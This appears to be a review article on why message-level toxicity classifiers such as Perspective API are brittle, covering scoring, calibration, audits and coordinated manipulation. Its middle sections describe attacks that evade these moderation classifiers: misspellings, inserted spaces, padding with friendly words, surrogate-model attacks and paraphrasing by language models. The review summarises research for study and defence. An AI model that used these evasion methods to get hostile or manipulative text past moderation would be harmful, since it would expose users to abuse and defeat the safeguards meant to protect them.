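# Why message-level toxicity classifiers are brittle, and whether subtler manipulation of public discourse can be detected by other means

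## How a toxicity score is made and what it leaves out

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely readers are to find a piece of text rude or hostile. Websites use these programs to sort comments for human moderators, to warn people before they post, and sometimes to reject comments outright. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Google and its unit Jigsaw launched in February 2017. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. When a news site sends Perspective a comment, it gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1 within a fraction of a second.

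Perspective is a message-level classifier, which means it scores each message without considering its author or the messages around it. This design has two weaknesses. Rewording a message can change its score without changing its meaning, and people can deliberately mislead the public in polite messages. Both weaknesses can be traced to how a score is made, from the first human judgement to the number on a moderator's screen.

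### Origins and definition

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign around video games. The meeting convinced the group that abuse drives people out of conversations. News publishers had a more practical problem with moderating comments. Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, describes a trial with the New York Times, whose moderators were reviewing about 11,000 comments a day before publication, so the newspaper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments.

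The definition of toxicity grew out of a concern about people leaving discussions. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone quit a discussion. This definition classifies a comment by its likely effect on readers, regardless of whether the comment is true, whether its author believes it, or whether the author is who they appear to be.

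The claim that toxic posts make people leave a discussion is open to dispute. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. Some readers leave when a discussion turns nasty and others stay to watch or join in, so the same text can be "toxic" for only some of its readers.

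### From annotators' labels to a score

The method comes from *Ex Machina* (2016), in which Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon studied personal attacks in 63 million comments on English Wikipedia's discussion pages. That was far more than people could read, so they paid crowdworkers to label a small part and trained a model to predict how they would label the rest. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9 percent were attacks, too few to train the model on. They therefore added 78,126 comments that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of their blocks. Of these, 16.9 percent were attacks.

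At least ten people labelled each comment, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wulczyn and his co-authors trained some models on the majority's yes-or-no verdict and others on the fraction of annotators who considered the comment an attack. If seven of ten did, the label was 0.7. Models trained on fractions did better, even at predicting the majority's verdict.

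Perspective kept the fractions and widened the question from personal attacks to toxicity. Between 3 and 10 people rated each comment, according to its developer documentation, part of which survives in ModsysML's *Google*, a set of notes for users of another moderation tool. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, its label is 0.6. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the published definition requires a comment to be rude or disrespectful *and* likely to make people leave, while the raters' instructions required only one or the other.

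Training then turns labelled comments into a model. The model is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. For each comment it produces a prediction *p*, which the training procedure compares with the label *y* by means of a penalty called cross-entropy:

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The procedure changes the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection. For a label of 0.6, the penalty is lowest when *p* is also 0.6. A well-trained model therefore estimates what share of raters would object to a comment, not how severe the comment is. A mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the raters miss.

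The models have changed over time. Wulczyn and colleagues counted short sequences of characters. Rieder and Skop describe a later production version that replaced each word with a list of numbers, similar for words of similar meaning, and fed these lists into a neural network. A fixed vocabulary of words or word-pieces is a drawback online, where people misspell words by accident or to get past filters.

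Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, therefore dropped the vocabulary. Their model starts from the raw bytes of the text and learns during training how to divide them. At each position, it forms blocks of one to four bytes and takes an average weighted by block size, using weights it has learned. It then shortens the sequence and passes it to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, which can use the rest of a text when representing each part. The team first trained the model to fill in hidden stretches of text, using about 4.6 billion online comments and messages mixed with general web pages, and then trained it on 38 million labelled records. Jigsaw put it into service for ten new languages on December 9, 2021. English and the other existing languages stayed on their older models at that point, though the team planned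 to move them too.

Rieder and Skop list five attributes besides toxicity that had reached production by 2021: severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Each has its own score. Jigsaw also offered experimental attributes, including "incoherent", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject", which it derived from the New York Times's moderation records. These come closer to an editor's idea of a poor comment, but they too apply to one comment at a time.

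### What the number means

Before customers get a raw score, Jigsaw normalises it against a collection that is half toxic and half harmless, as Hartmann and colleagues report from its technical documentation. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) understood the main purpose to be keeping a cutoff such as 0.8 about as useful after Jigsaw updates a model as it was before. The adjustment uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, so a comment with a higher raw score does not end up below one with a lower raw score.

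The even mix matters because no ordinary forum resembles it. Suppose that a score *s* is exactly the probability of toxicity in a collection where half the comments are toxic. In a forum where the toxic share is π, and where toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same as in the test collection, Bayes' rule gives the probability as

*s*π / [*s*π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π)]

For a score of 0.9 and a toxic share of 1 percent, about the rate of attacks in the random Wikipedia sample, the calculated probability that a comment is toxic is 0.083, so eleven out of twelve comments with that score would be harmless.

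To compare Perspective scores with human judgements, Vidgen and colleagues took 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in Britain's 2017 election and sampled 1,000 of them evenly across the range of scores. Five trained annotators labelled each sampled tweet. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that the majority would call the tweet toxic. The rarity of toxic tweets may not fully explain this gap, since the annotators also differed enormously. The strictest marked 103 of the tweets as toxic and the most lenient marked 12. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had personally experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

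A site that uses the scores must choose a threshold above which it flags a message. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for publishers' comment sections, rejects comments above 0.8 by default. The suggested settings for the forum software Discourse warn the writer at about 0.85 and alert moderators above 0.9. In its documentation, Jigsaw advised social scientists to try 0.7 or 0.9, and people filtering training data for other models to use 0.9 or 0.95. It also advised against fully automated moderation. Because Jigsaw kept retraining the models, the same message could score above a threshold at one time and below it at another. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) documents significant shifts in the scores over time.

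### Measuring a classifier

Researchers use a few measures to describe how well a classifier performs, and an invented example can illustrate them. A site runs 1,000 comments, 50 toxic and 950 harmless, through a classifier and tries two thresholds.

| Threshold | Toxic comments flagged (of 50) | Harmless comments flagged (of 950) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
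| 0.9 | 25 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, which is 40 of 50 at the lower threshold. The false negative rate is the share it misses, here 0.20. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, 40 of 60. At the higher threshold, the classifier flags 15 fewer harmless comments but misses 15 more toxic ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it stays low if either of them is low. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a program that flags nothing would classify 95 percent of the comments correctly.

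AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment in which the toxic comment has the higher score. With 50 toxic and 950 harmless comments, there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. If the toxic comment scores higher in 45,125 of them, the AUC is 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5.

A classifier with a high AUC can still have poor precision. Suppose the same classifier, with the threshold at 0.8, runs on 1,000 comments of which only 10 are toxic. It still catches 80 percent of the toxic comments (8) and flags about 2 percent of the harmless ones (21). Precision drops from 67 percent to 28 percent, although the classifier is the same. This matters even more for covert campaigns, whose members may be a tiny fraction of all accounts.

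Each of these figures also depends on the comments used to measure it. Lees and colleagues report an AUC of 0.977 for their model on English comments from Perspective's own traffic. Vidgen and colleagues measured 0.899 for the 2020 version of Perspective on their election tweets. When Lees and colleagues trained their model further on covert toxicity, such as microaggressions, and tested it on that task, it scored 0.607, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. No other model in their comparison did better.

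### Uptake and closure

Perspective spread well beyond newspapers. Its publishing customers included the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Vox Media. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports more than 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day, and says the service helped the Times triple the number of articles open to comments.

Researchers adopted Perspective because it was free, fast and easy to use. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 tested Perspective or used it as a baseline, and 50 used it for measurement in social science, for example to track incivility in political debate. Developers of language models also used it widely. They removed high-scoring text from training data in 29 papers and scored the output of finished models in 61. Hartmann and colleagues object that using the same tool to filter the data and evaluate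 the model hides the tool's mistakes, because the model and the test share them.

Perspective ends on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and the company is moving on to new challenges. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can at least compare old results with those from new tools.

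Perspective's users have several alternatives. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so its scores reflect much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI runs a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories. Many sites are turning to a language-model judge, a general language model that is given a written policy and asked whether a text breaks it. On Discourse's support forum, people losing Perspective are advised to use the software's own AI triage, which each community can adapt to its own rules. A language-model judge may handle hints and irony better, but if it receives one comment at a time, it still has no information about the thread or the author.

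### Toxicity, hate speech and manipulation

People who use toxicity scores often want to know about hate speech or manipulation, which are different from toxicity. Hate speech attacks individuals or groups for protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. It can be crude, but it can also be implicit hostility, which expresses contempt or exclusion without slurs, insults or threats. Manipulation of discourse here means a hidden attempt to shift what people believe, or what they think others believe.

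In an online debate about closing a town's hospital, a resident might write that the plan is bloody stupid and the councillors are idiots. That comment is toxic by Jigsaw's definition, but it is sincere. Someone else might suggest, in measured language, that the hospital would be affordable if it stopped treating families of a certain faith. That is hate speech, but its polite wording may keep its toxicity score low. A contractor might also run thirty accounts, each posting a polite note from a supposed local parent who has reluctantly come to support the closure. None of these notes is rude or hateful, and some may contain nothing false about the hospital. They may work by framing, which means steering readers' judgement through what a text selects, stresses or leaves out. They also deceive readers about the number of speakers, because readers believe they have heard from thirty neighbours.

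A toxicity classifier can misjudge hostility, and it can miss manipulation that isn't hostile. MIT Technology Review's *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017) describes a reporter's tests the day after the launch, in which the classifier gave "I fucking love this" 94 out of 100 and "You should be made into a lamp" 4. The second phrase is an allusion to the Holocaust that people were sending to journalists. Better training might fix such errors. But even a flawless toxicity classifier would correctly give each of the thirty courteous notes a low score, and a careful human reader who saw only one of them would have little reason to suspect it.

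### Units of scoring

Evidence from outside the message would give the contractor away, and the available evidence depends on the unit that a detector scores. The smallest unit is the message. The next is the conversation, where the order of replies can show that a discussion is turning hostile or that a harmless-looking remark answers something vile. But more context does not necessarily help a classifier. In one study on Jigsaw's *Research* page, many annotators' verdicts could flip without the surrounding context, yet adding context did not improve the classifiers.

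A detector can also score an account, using its history, posting times or sudden changes of topic. Perspective's developers deliberately avoided this, and the tool's documentation cites users' privacy and lists judging a person's character among the uses to avoid. The Wikipedia study also relied on text alone, so that anyone could test the model's strengths and weaknesses by typing in examples, and so that the model could work on other sites. Wulczyn and colleagues found that most personal attacks on Wikipedia did not come from a small set of malicious users, so a system that looked only for bad accounts would have missed much of the abuse.

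The natural unit for analysing the thirty fake parents is the group, because each account may look normal even when together they post at the same hours, share the same links or repeat the same phrases. Analysts look for these patterns with a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose behaviour is more alike than chance would explain. But organic accounts, meaning those outside the operation, may also behave alike, as when real parents organise a campaign in a group chat. A false accusation against a group harms many people at once. Scoring accounts and groups also requires more personal data than scoring a sentence.

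The largest unit is the discourse as a whole, where the aim may be to estimate prevalence, the share of messages in a collection that are harmful, without deciding which ones are. Vidgen and colleagues give a simple example. If fifty tweets each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic, about ten of them probably are, though nobody can say which ten. This works only if the probabilities are sound, and Perspective's raw scores on the election tweets they studied were not. A regulator or a newspaper can use a prevalence estimate to see that a debate is getting worse, but a moderator can't use it to decide whom to ban.

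## Attack experiments: the same hostile message in altered wording

In an attack experiment, researchers take a hostile message that a classifier flags, change its wording while keeping it understandable, and score it again. Since the meaning stays the same, a drop in the score must come from the wording. Such an experiment can prove that a classifier fails under a given kind of change, but not how often people on a real site make that change.

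### The first test of Perspective

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) describes a test run on February 24, 2017, in the month Perspective launched. The researchers took nine rude phrases about climate change, Brexit and the American election from the service's demonstration page and altered the insulting words by hand, for example by doubling a letter or adding a stray punctuation mark. The original phrases received toxicity scores of 79 to 91 percent, averaging 85, while the altered versions scored 2 to 20 percent, averaging 14.

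The team also tried the reverse by putting "not" in front of the insults. A sentence saying that some voters are not idiots is harmless, but the nine negated phrases still scored 76 percent on average.

Hosseini and colleagues found Perspective fairly robust to random misspellings, so an attacker had to try several before one worked. But a misspelling that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an attacker could collect the successful ones and reuse them.

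### Why a small change matters

A classifier learns from labelled comments which patterns of letters and words tend to accompany a toxic label. As an invented and much simplified example, suppose a classifier starts with a total of −2, adds 4 for "idiot", subtracts 0.3 for "not" and 1.5 for "lovely", and ignores all other words. It then turns the total *t* into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

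| Message | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | 2 | 0.88 |
| The same message with "idiot" misspelled | −2 | 0.12 |
| You are not an idiot | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| You are an idiot, lovely | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The misspelled insult has no weight because it never appeared in the training data. "Not" occurs in rude and polite comments alike, so it barely changes the toxicity score. Friendly words occur mostly in harmless comments, so they lower the score even when they are next to an insult.

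Real classifiers also use word order and context, but they still depend heavily on particular words. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) masked the words of 1,000 texts one at a time and recorded how the scores changed. The words that most influenced Perspective's scores were mainly names of groups, such as "gay" and "whites", and disparaging words such as "inferior".

Swearwords raise a message's score, just as friendly words lower it. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) added a common swearword to "You are great", and Perspective's score rose from 0.03 to 0.82. Shen and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale when they tested Perspective on text from language models. Among GPT-3.5's harmless texts, 17 percent contained profanity, and Perspective classified 82 percent correctly. Among GPT-4's harmless texts, 53 percent contained profanity,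 and Perspective classified only 46 percent correctly.

### Seven detectors and six kinds of change

Gröndahl and colleagues tested whether the weakness was specific to Perspective by rebuilding seven hate-speech detectors from four published papers. Two of the detectors counted short sequences of characters, and five worked with whole words. The team applied six automatic changes to the hateful messages in each detector's test set and measured F1 for the hateful class. They then retrained the detectors on altered examples, a defence called adversarial training, and measured F1 again.

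| Change to the hateful messages | Two character-based detectors | After retraining | Five word-based detectors | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.43–0.76 | – |
| Typos | 0.55–0.60 | 0.71 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.35–0.67 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.33–0.77 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.34–0.66 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
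| Common words added | 0.48–0.50 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.04–0.64 | 0.38–0.75 |
| Words typical of harmless messages added | 0.47–0.48 | 0.67 | 0.01–0.50 | 0.27–0.74 |

The character-based detectors did better because a misspelled word still shares most of its letter sequences with the original. A word-based detector replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown" symbol. A message without spaces becomes a single unknown word, so its classification depends on what the detector happened to learn about that symbol. One word-based detector did unusually well on tweets that were offensive but not hateful, but only because more than 40 percent of the words in those tweets were unknown to it and it associated unknown words with harmless text.

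Another attack adds words to a message and leaves the hateful part untouched. Character-based detectors are no safer from it. Gröndahl and colleagues explain that a classifier weighs all the material in a message and picks the better represented class, rather than checking whether any hateful content is present. A human moderator would still object to a slur followed by forty pleasant words. Retraining helped most of the detectors, but the researchers argue that enough added material could in principle push any text classifier towards a chosen verdict.

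They also tried Perspective on the nine phrases that Hosseini's team had used. Changing the word boundaries and adding one friendly word lowered every phrase's score from 0.88 or more to 0.37 or less. The misspellings from 2017 were now much less effective. The misspelled phrases had scored between 0.02 and 0.20, but now scored between 0.38 and 0.94, and six of the nine scored at least 0.70.

No readers took part in these tests. The authors inferred from research on reading that people would still understand the altered messages. This is plausible for typos but less so for a long comment without spaces.

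### Practising on another model

An attacker who tests altered messages on Perspective has to send many requests, and Hosseini and colleagues had suggested blocking users who repeatedly fail to get a message through. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can practise on a separate model instead. They trained their own toxicity classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Alphabet had released. Because they had full access to this model, they could calculate which single-character change would increase its error most. They collected thousands of these changes and trained a second neural network to make similar ones, which made the attack 19 to 39 times faster than comparable searches.

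They changed characters in 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer labeled the comments toxic, which took an average of five characters per comment. Perspective scored the altered comments at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.9 for the originals.

Gil and colleagues report in their abstract that the attack flipped Perspective's label in 42 percent of cases, but this figure includes comments that moved only from toxic to uncertain. They counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, scores below 0.3 as non-toxic and everything between as uncertain. The difference between uncertain and non-toxic hardly matters for a site that rejects comments above 0.8, because it would publish a comment that scores 0.67 as well as one that scores below 0.3. A site that sends uncertain comments to a moderator would still catch many of them.

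This study did include human readers, five annotators who judged 150 sentences. They called 89.8 percent of the unaltered toxic sentences toxic and 87.6 percent of the altered ones. The altered sentences came from a slightly different version of the attack than the one used against Perspective, but it made the same kind of changes.

Shen and colleagues later measured how much less often an attack succeeds when it is developed on a copy of Perspective instead of Perspective itself. They trained a local copy on Perspective's outputs for several thousand texts and used it to develop word substitutions. About 47 percent of the altered texts passed the real Perspective on the first attempt. When the same attack could query Perspective directly, which it did about 329 times per text on average, 97 percent passed.

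### Misspellings from real users

Misspellings generated by an algorithm may not resemble anything a person would write. For *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) therefore collected misspellings that people had used. They searched more than 18 million texts, including tweets, Reddit posts, and Wikipedia and news comments, for words that sound like a known word and differ from it by only a few characters, and found more than 600,000 variants. Some were ordinary typos or drawn-out letters. Others added meaning, for example by capitalizing letters within a party's name to spell an insult.

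To see how realistic the older attacks were, the team generated variants of about 3,000 offensive words and looked for them in 34 million news comments. Only 7 percent of the variants from TextBugger, a well-known attack program meant to imitate human typos, appeared in the comments, compared with 56 percent of the collected misspellings. Human judges also found that messages with the collected misspellings kept their meaning better and looked more like human writing.

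The team then tested Perspective on 200 toxic texts. It recognised 95 percent of them in their original form, 90 percent when random human misspellings replaced a quarter of the words, and 82 percent when they replaced half. (Le and colleagues call this figure precision, but since all 200 texts were toxic, it must be recall, the share of toxic texts that Perspective caught.) When an algorithm searched for the most damaging variants, using both human and TextBugger misspellings, the share fell to 12 percent.

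The gap between 82 and 12 percent is the most useful result here. Careless spelling, even a lot of it, makes Perspective miss a moderate number of toxic comments. Detection falls sharply when someone searches for changes that evade the classifier. Most angry commenters will not do that, but someone who runs many accounts for a living might.

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) turned the collected misspellings into a test set. They changed one important word in each of 2,120 toxic comments and asked five crowdworkers to judge each pair. They removed the tasks in which workers failed to find the altered word, and then the unconvincing variants, which left 1,339 comments. With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4 percent of the clean versions and 67.2 percent of the altered ones.

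Perspective still did better on the altered comments than the other models. The next best, a version of the language model BERT, caught 55.7 percent. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to BERT, because the researchers used a BERT model to choose which word to change in each comment.

### Repairing the spelling

A misspelled word has a correct form, so a program can try to restore it before the message reaches the classifier. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) tested this in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, using 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website. They generated 1,000 moderately distorted and 1,000 severely distorted variants of each comment. Perspective's average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments under moderate distortion and for 22 under severe distortion.

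Their filter looks for approximate matches to a list of toxic words and replaces each match with the standard spelling. With the filter, average scores were within 0.03 of the original for 21 comments at the moderate level and 20 at the severe level. The largest remaining gap was 0.26. Processing took about twice as long.

These are good results, but the conditions favoured the filter. The researchers had built its word list from the same 24 comments, so the list already contained the words the filter had to find. A real site would need a much longer list and would have to keep it up to date. The experiment also did not measure how often the filter would turn an innocent string of letters into an insult, a risk that Hosseini and colleagues had raised about spell-checking.

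General spell-checkers don't need such a list, but they repair less. Ye and colleagues ran four of them on their human-written variants, and they restored between 58.3 and 75.5 percent of the altered words. The spell-checkers handled unusual capitals easily but had more trouble with repeated letters, with success rates between 29 and 70 percent. Even a successful repair can remove the insult when it depends on a capitalised pun, because converting the word to lower case erases the pun.

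Another approach is to build a classifier that depends less on spelling, such as Perspective's byte-based model. To test it, Lees and colleagues replaced 10 to 50 percent of the letters in English news comments with lookalikes. Every model, including the older Perspective, got worse as more letters were replaced, but the new model had the highest AUC at every level. After further training on comments with 30 percent of the letters replaced, its AUC returned to 0.86, the same as on clean text. A competing word-piece model stayed about two points below its own clean result.

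The authors call this a controlled comparison, not a realistic sample of attacks. The replacements were random, whereas an attacker would search for the ones most likely to evade the classifier.

The Perspective service also improved over time. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano scored their 24 comments in February 2017 and again that September. By then the toxic originals scored higher and the negated versions lower, though most of the negated versions still scored above 0.5. In 2022, Ye and colleagues checked four altered sentences from earlier papers. Their published scores had been between 0.07 and 0.27, and they now scored 0.55, 0.74, 0.86 and 0.88. Four sentences are a small sample, and a company would fix famous examples first, but an attack paper from 2017 is still poor evidence about a classifier several years later.

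The most recent comparison supports the view that the older spelling attacks have weakened. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tried three of them on thirteen current moderation systems, using harmful sentences of at most ten words. Perspective missed 32 to 33 percent of the altered sentences, but it had already missed 6 to 38 percent of the unaltered ones, depending on the category of harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small general language model from Google, missed 0 to 8 percent before the attacks and 5 to 8 percent after.

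Shen and colleagues had reported a far higher success rate for one of the same spelling attacks, with 78 percent of altered texts passing Perspective. They used longer passages written by language models, altered only texts that Perspective had caught, and allowed about 126 queries per text. Any of these differences could help explain the gap, so neither percentage describes Perspective in general.

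Attackers can also disguise a hostile message without misspelling anything, so a spell-checker cannot help. Yang and colleagues placed harmful words within harmless text and used visual layout to make them stand out to readers. Most moderation systems receive a plain sequence of characters in which this layout is missing or hard to interpret. In the arrangement that worked best for readers, 92 percent of participants recognised the harmful message. Perspective caught between 1 and 6 percent of these messages, depending on the category, and no system in that comparison caught more than 17 percent in any category. Mixing in harmless text was enough by itself to get about 70 percent of messages past Perspective, a weakness that Gröndahl and colleagues had described eight years earlier.

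### Rewording the whole message

If an attacker replaces a crude insult with a different sentence that conveys the same contempt, the new sentence is correct English with no altered words to restore, so the classifier has to recognise its meaning. The attack can also fail because a paraphrase can lose the hostility along with the hostile words.

Shen and colleagues took 120 hateful texts written by language models that Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and an open-source detector called TweetHate had all caught. They applied five attacks, including adding typos, replacing single words with near-synonyms, and paraphrasing with a language model. For a random sample of 30 texts, three of the researchers checked whether each altered version was still hateful and still aimed at the same group.

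| Attack on Perspective | Passed Perspective | Equally hateful, among those checked | Both, as a rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 78% | 76% | 59% |
| Near-synonyms | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| Near-synonyms, leaving names of groups alone | 85% | 95% | 81% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 82% | 35% | 29% |

The last column is the product of the two before it and is only approximate, because few texts were checked. It ranks the attacks quite differently from the pass rate alone. Paraphrase has nearly as high a pass rate as the other attacks, but most of the paraphrases that passed had become milder or had changed their target, so Perspective was arguably right to let them through. The pattern was similar for OpenAI's service, where 94 percent of paraphrases passed and 44 percent of those checked were equally hateful. Replacing single words was more effective because it preserved more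 of the message, and it was most effective when the researchers left the names of the targeted groups unchanged.

The low figure for paraphrase probably understates what is possible now. The paraphrasing model, BLOOMZ-3B, was small even by the standards of 2025, and a more capable model should be better at changing the words while keeping the meaning. But Shen and colleagues also asked language models to write subtler hate speech from the start, and although some of it got past weaker detectors, OpenAI's service and TweetHate could still detect it.

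Rewording also makes it harder to distinguish evading a classifier from writing a different kind of message. As the insults disappear, the text becomes more like implicit hostility, which classifiers often miss even when nobody is trying to deceive them. More training on misspellings would not solve that problem, because the classifier would have to learn what a polite sentence implies.

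## Audits of classifiers on test sets and real posts

An audit runs a classifier on texts that people have labelled and counts its mistakes. The texts include both harmless and hostile ones, so the audit can find false alarms as well as misses. Some auditors write their own test sentences, which lets them isolate one kind of mistake at a time. Others label a sample of ordinary posts, which takes far more work because hostile posts are rare, but shows how a classifier would perform on a real site.

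### Polite sentences that Perspective scores low

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote a test set called SASS to look for harmful remarks that Perspective misses. It has 250 sentences in ten categories. Eight categories contain harmful remarks with little or no crude language, such as stereotyping, blackmail and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). The ninth contains harmless sentences that look toxic, mostly because of a swearword, and the tenth contains neutral sentences. The three authors rated all the sentences themselves. The table shows six of the categories.

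| Category | Authors' average rating | Perspective's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Sexual harassment | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Blackmail | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Gaslighting | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 0.05 | 0.81 |

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective had a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.08. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, reached an F1 of 0.61 with a few-shot prompt containing two labelled examples.

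The way Piedras and colleagues chose the sentences explains much of Perspective's result. They first tested 15 of the 25 sentences in each category on Perspective, and in the harmful categories they kept only those that scored below 0.5. Perspective was bound to miss these, so its recall could not have been much above 0.44 even if it had caught every other harmful sentence. The researchers used what they had learned from the first 15 sentences to write the remaining ten in each category. They acknowledge that the low score is no surprise and offer it as a baseline for later versions of Perspective.

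The ratings are also open to dispute. Piedras and colleagues assumed that the writer meant harm, that the context made the remark worse, and that a sentence was toxic if even a small minority of readers would leave because of it. Under these rules "You shouldn't think that way" counts as gaslighting, although a friend might say it kindly. Perspective gave it 0.11, which may be a fair estimate of how many people would object to the sentence by itself. Piedras and colleagues reply that this is the problem, because a score based on the majority of annotators doesn't reflect the views of the people a remark is most likely to hurt. Their objection to the definition of toxicity is reasonable, but they did not ask a wider group of raters whether the majority would consider the sentences harmless.

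By the paper's ratings, 72.4 percent of the sentences are toxic, so a program that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of 0.84, higher than GPT-3's 0.61. GPT-3's precision was 0.73, almost the same as the share of toxic sentences in the set, which means that it flagged about half of the toxic sentences and about half of the harmless ones. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate speech benchmark, the two systems' scores were much closer, with an F1 of 0.48 for Perspective and 0.52 for GPT-3.

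SASS shows that Perspective can give low scores to recognisable harassment and contempt in polite language. Perspective also made the opposite mistake, scoring all 18 harmless sentences with swearwords above 0.5. SASS can't be used to estimate how common either mistake is.

### One kind of mistake at a time

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose and labelled the sentences in *HateCheck* more carefully. They interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and asked what moderation systems tend to get wrong. They used the answers and earlier research to design 29 functional tests, each a set of short sentences that checks one ability. They produced most of the sentences by filling in templates such as "I hate [group]" with seven groups. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers kept the 3,728 on which at least four agreed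 with the intended label.

They tested Perspective in December 2020, using its identity attack score and a threshold of 0.5.

| Kind of sentence | Correct label | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Hateful | 100% |
| Implicit derogation, such as saying that a group belongs in a zoo | Hateful | 85% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 66% |
| Swearing about everyday matters | Not hateful | 98% |
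| Neutral statement that names a group | Not hateful | 84% |
| Positive statement that names a group | Not hateful | 54% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it once insulted | Not hateful | 28% |
| Objection to a hateful remark that refers to it | Not hateful | 18% |
| Objection to a hateful remark that quotes it | Not hateful | 16% |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | Not hateful | 4% |

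Perspective classified 89.5 percent of the hateful sentences correctly but only 48.2 percent of the non-hateful ones. Its failures on negation match those Hosseini and colleagues found three years earlier, when putting "not" in front of an insult barely lowered the score. Its failures on counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hateful remarks, have a similar cause, because a reply saying it is hurtful to call immigrants scum repeats nearly all the words of the original insult.

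These false alarms affect people who use reclaimed slurs for their own group and people who answer hateful remarks, who are often trying to moderate the discussion themselves. A site that deleted everything above the threshold would remove many of their comments along with the abuse.

A classifier can avoid these mistakes by flagging very little. SiftNinja, another commercial service in the study, got about 80 percent of the counter-speech right but recognised only 9 percent of the hateful sentences.

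Perspective did about equally well for all seven groups, with an accuracy between 79.6 and 80.8 percent. The templates differ only in the group's name, so any difference in accuracy between groups comes from the name. A BERT model that the researchers trained on hate speech misclassified sentences about women roughly twice as often as sentences about most other groups.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. They left out anything that depends on context outside the sentence, and they left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

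### When a group's name raises the score

In 2018, Dixon and other researchers at Jigsaw reported that simply naming a group could raise a toxicity score, according to Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review of Perspective. Harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, probably because most of the training comments with the word "gay" were abusive. Jigsaw later ran a public competition to find models with less of this bias.

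Dialect can have the same effect as a group's name. The 2026 review cites evidence that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English. If developers filter a language model's training data with Perspective and it wrongly flags a dialect as abusive, the model is trained on less of that dialect and may handle it worse.

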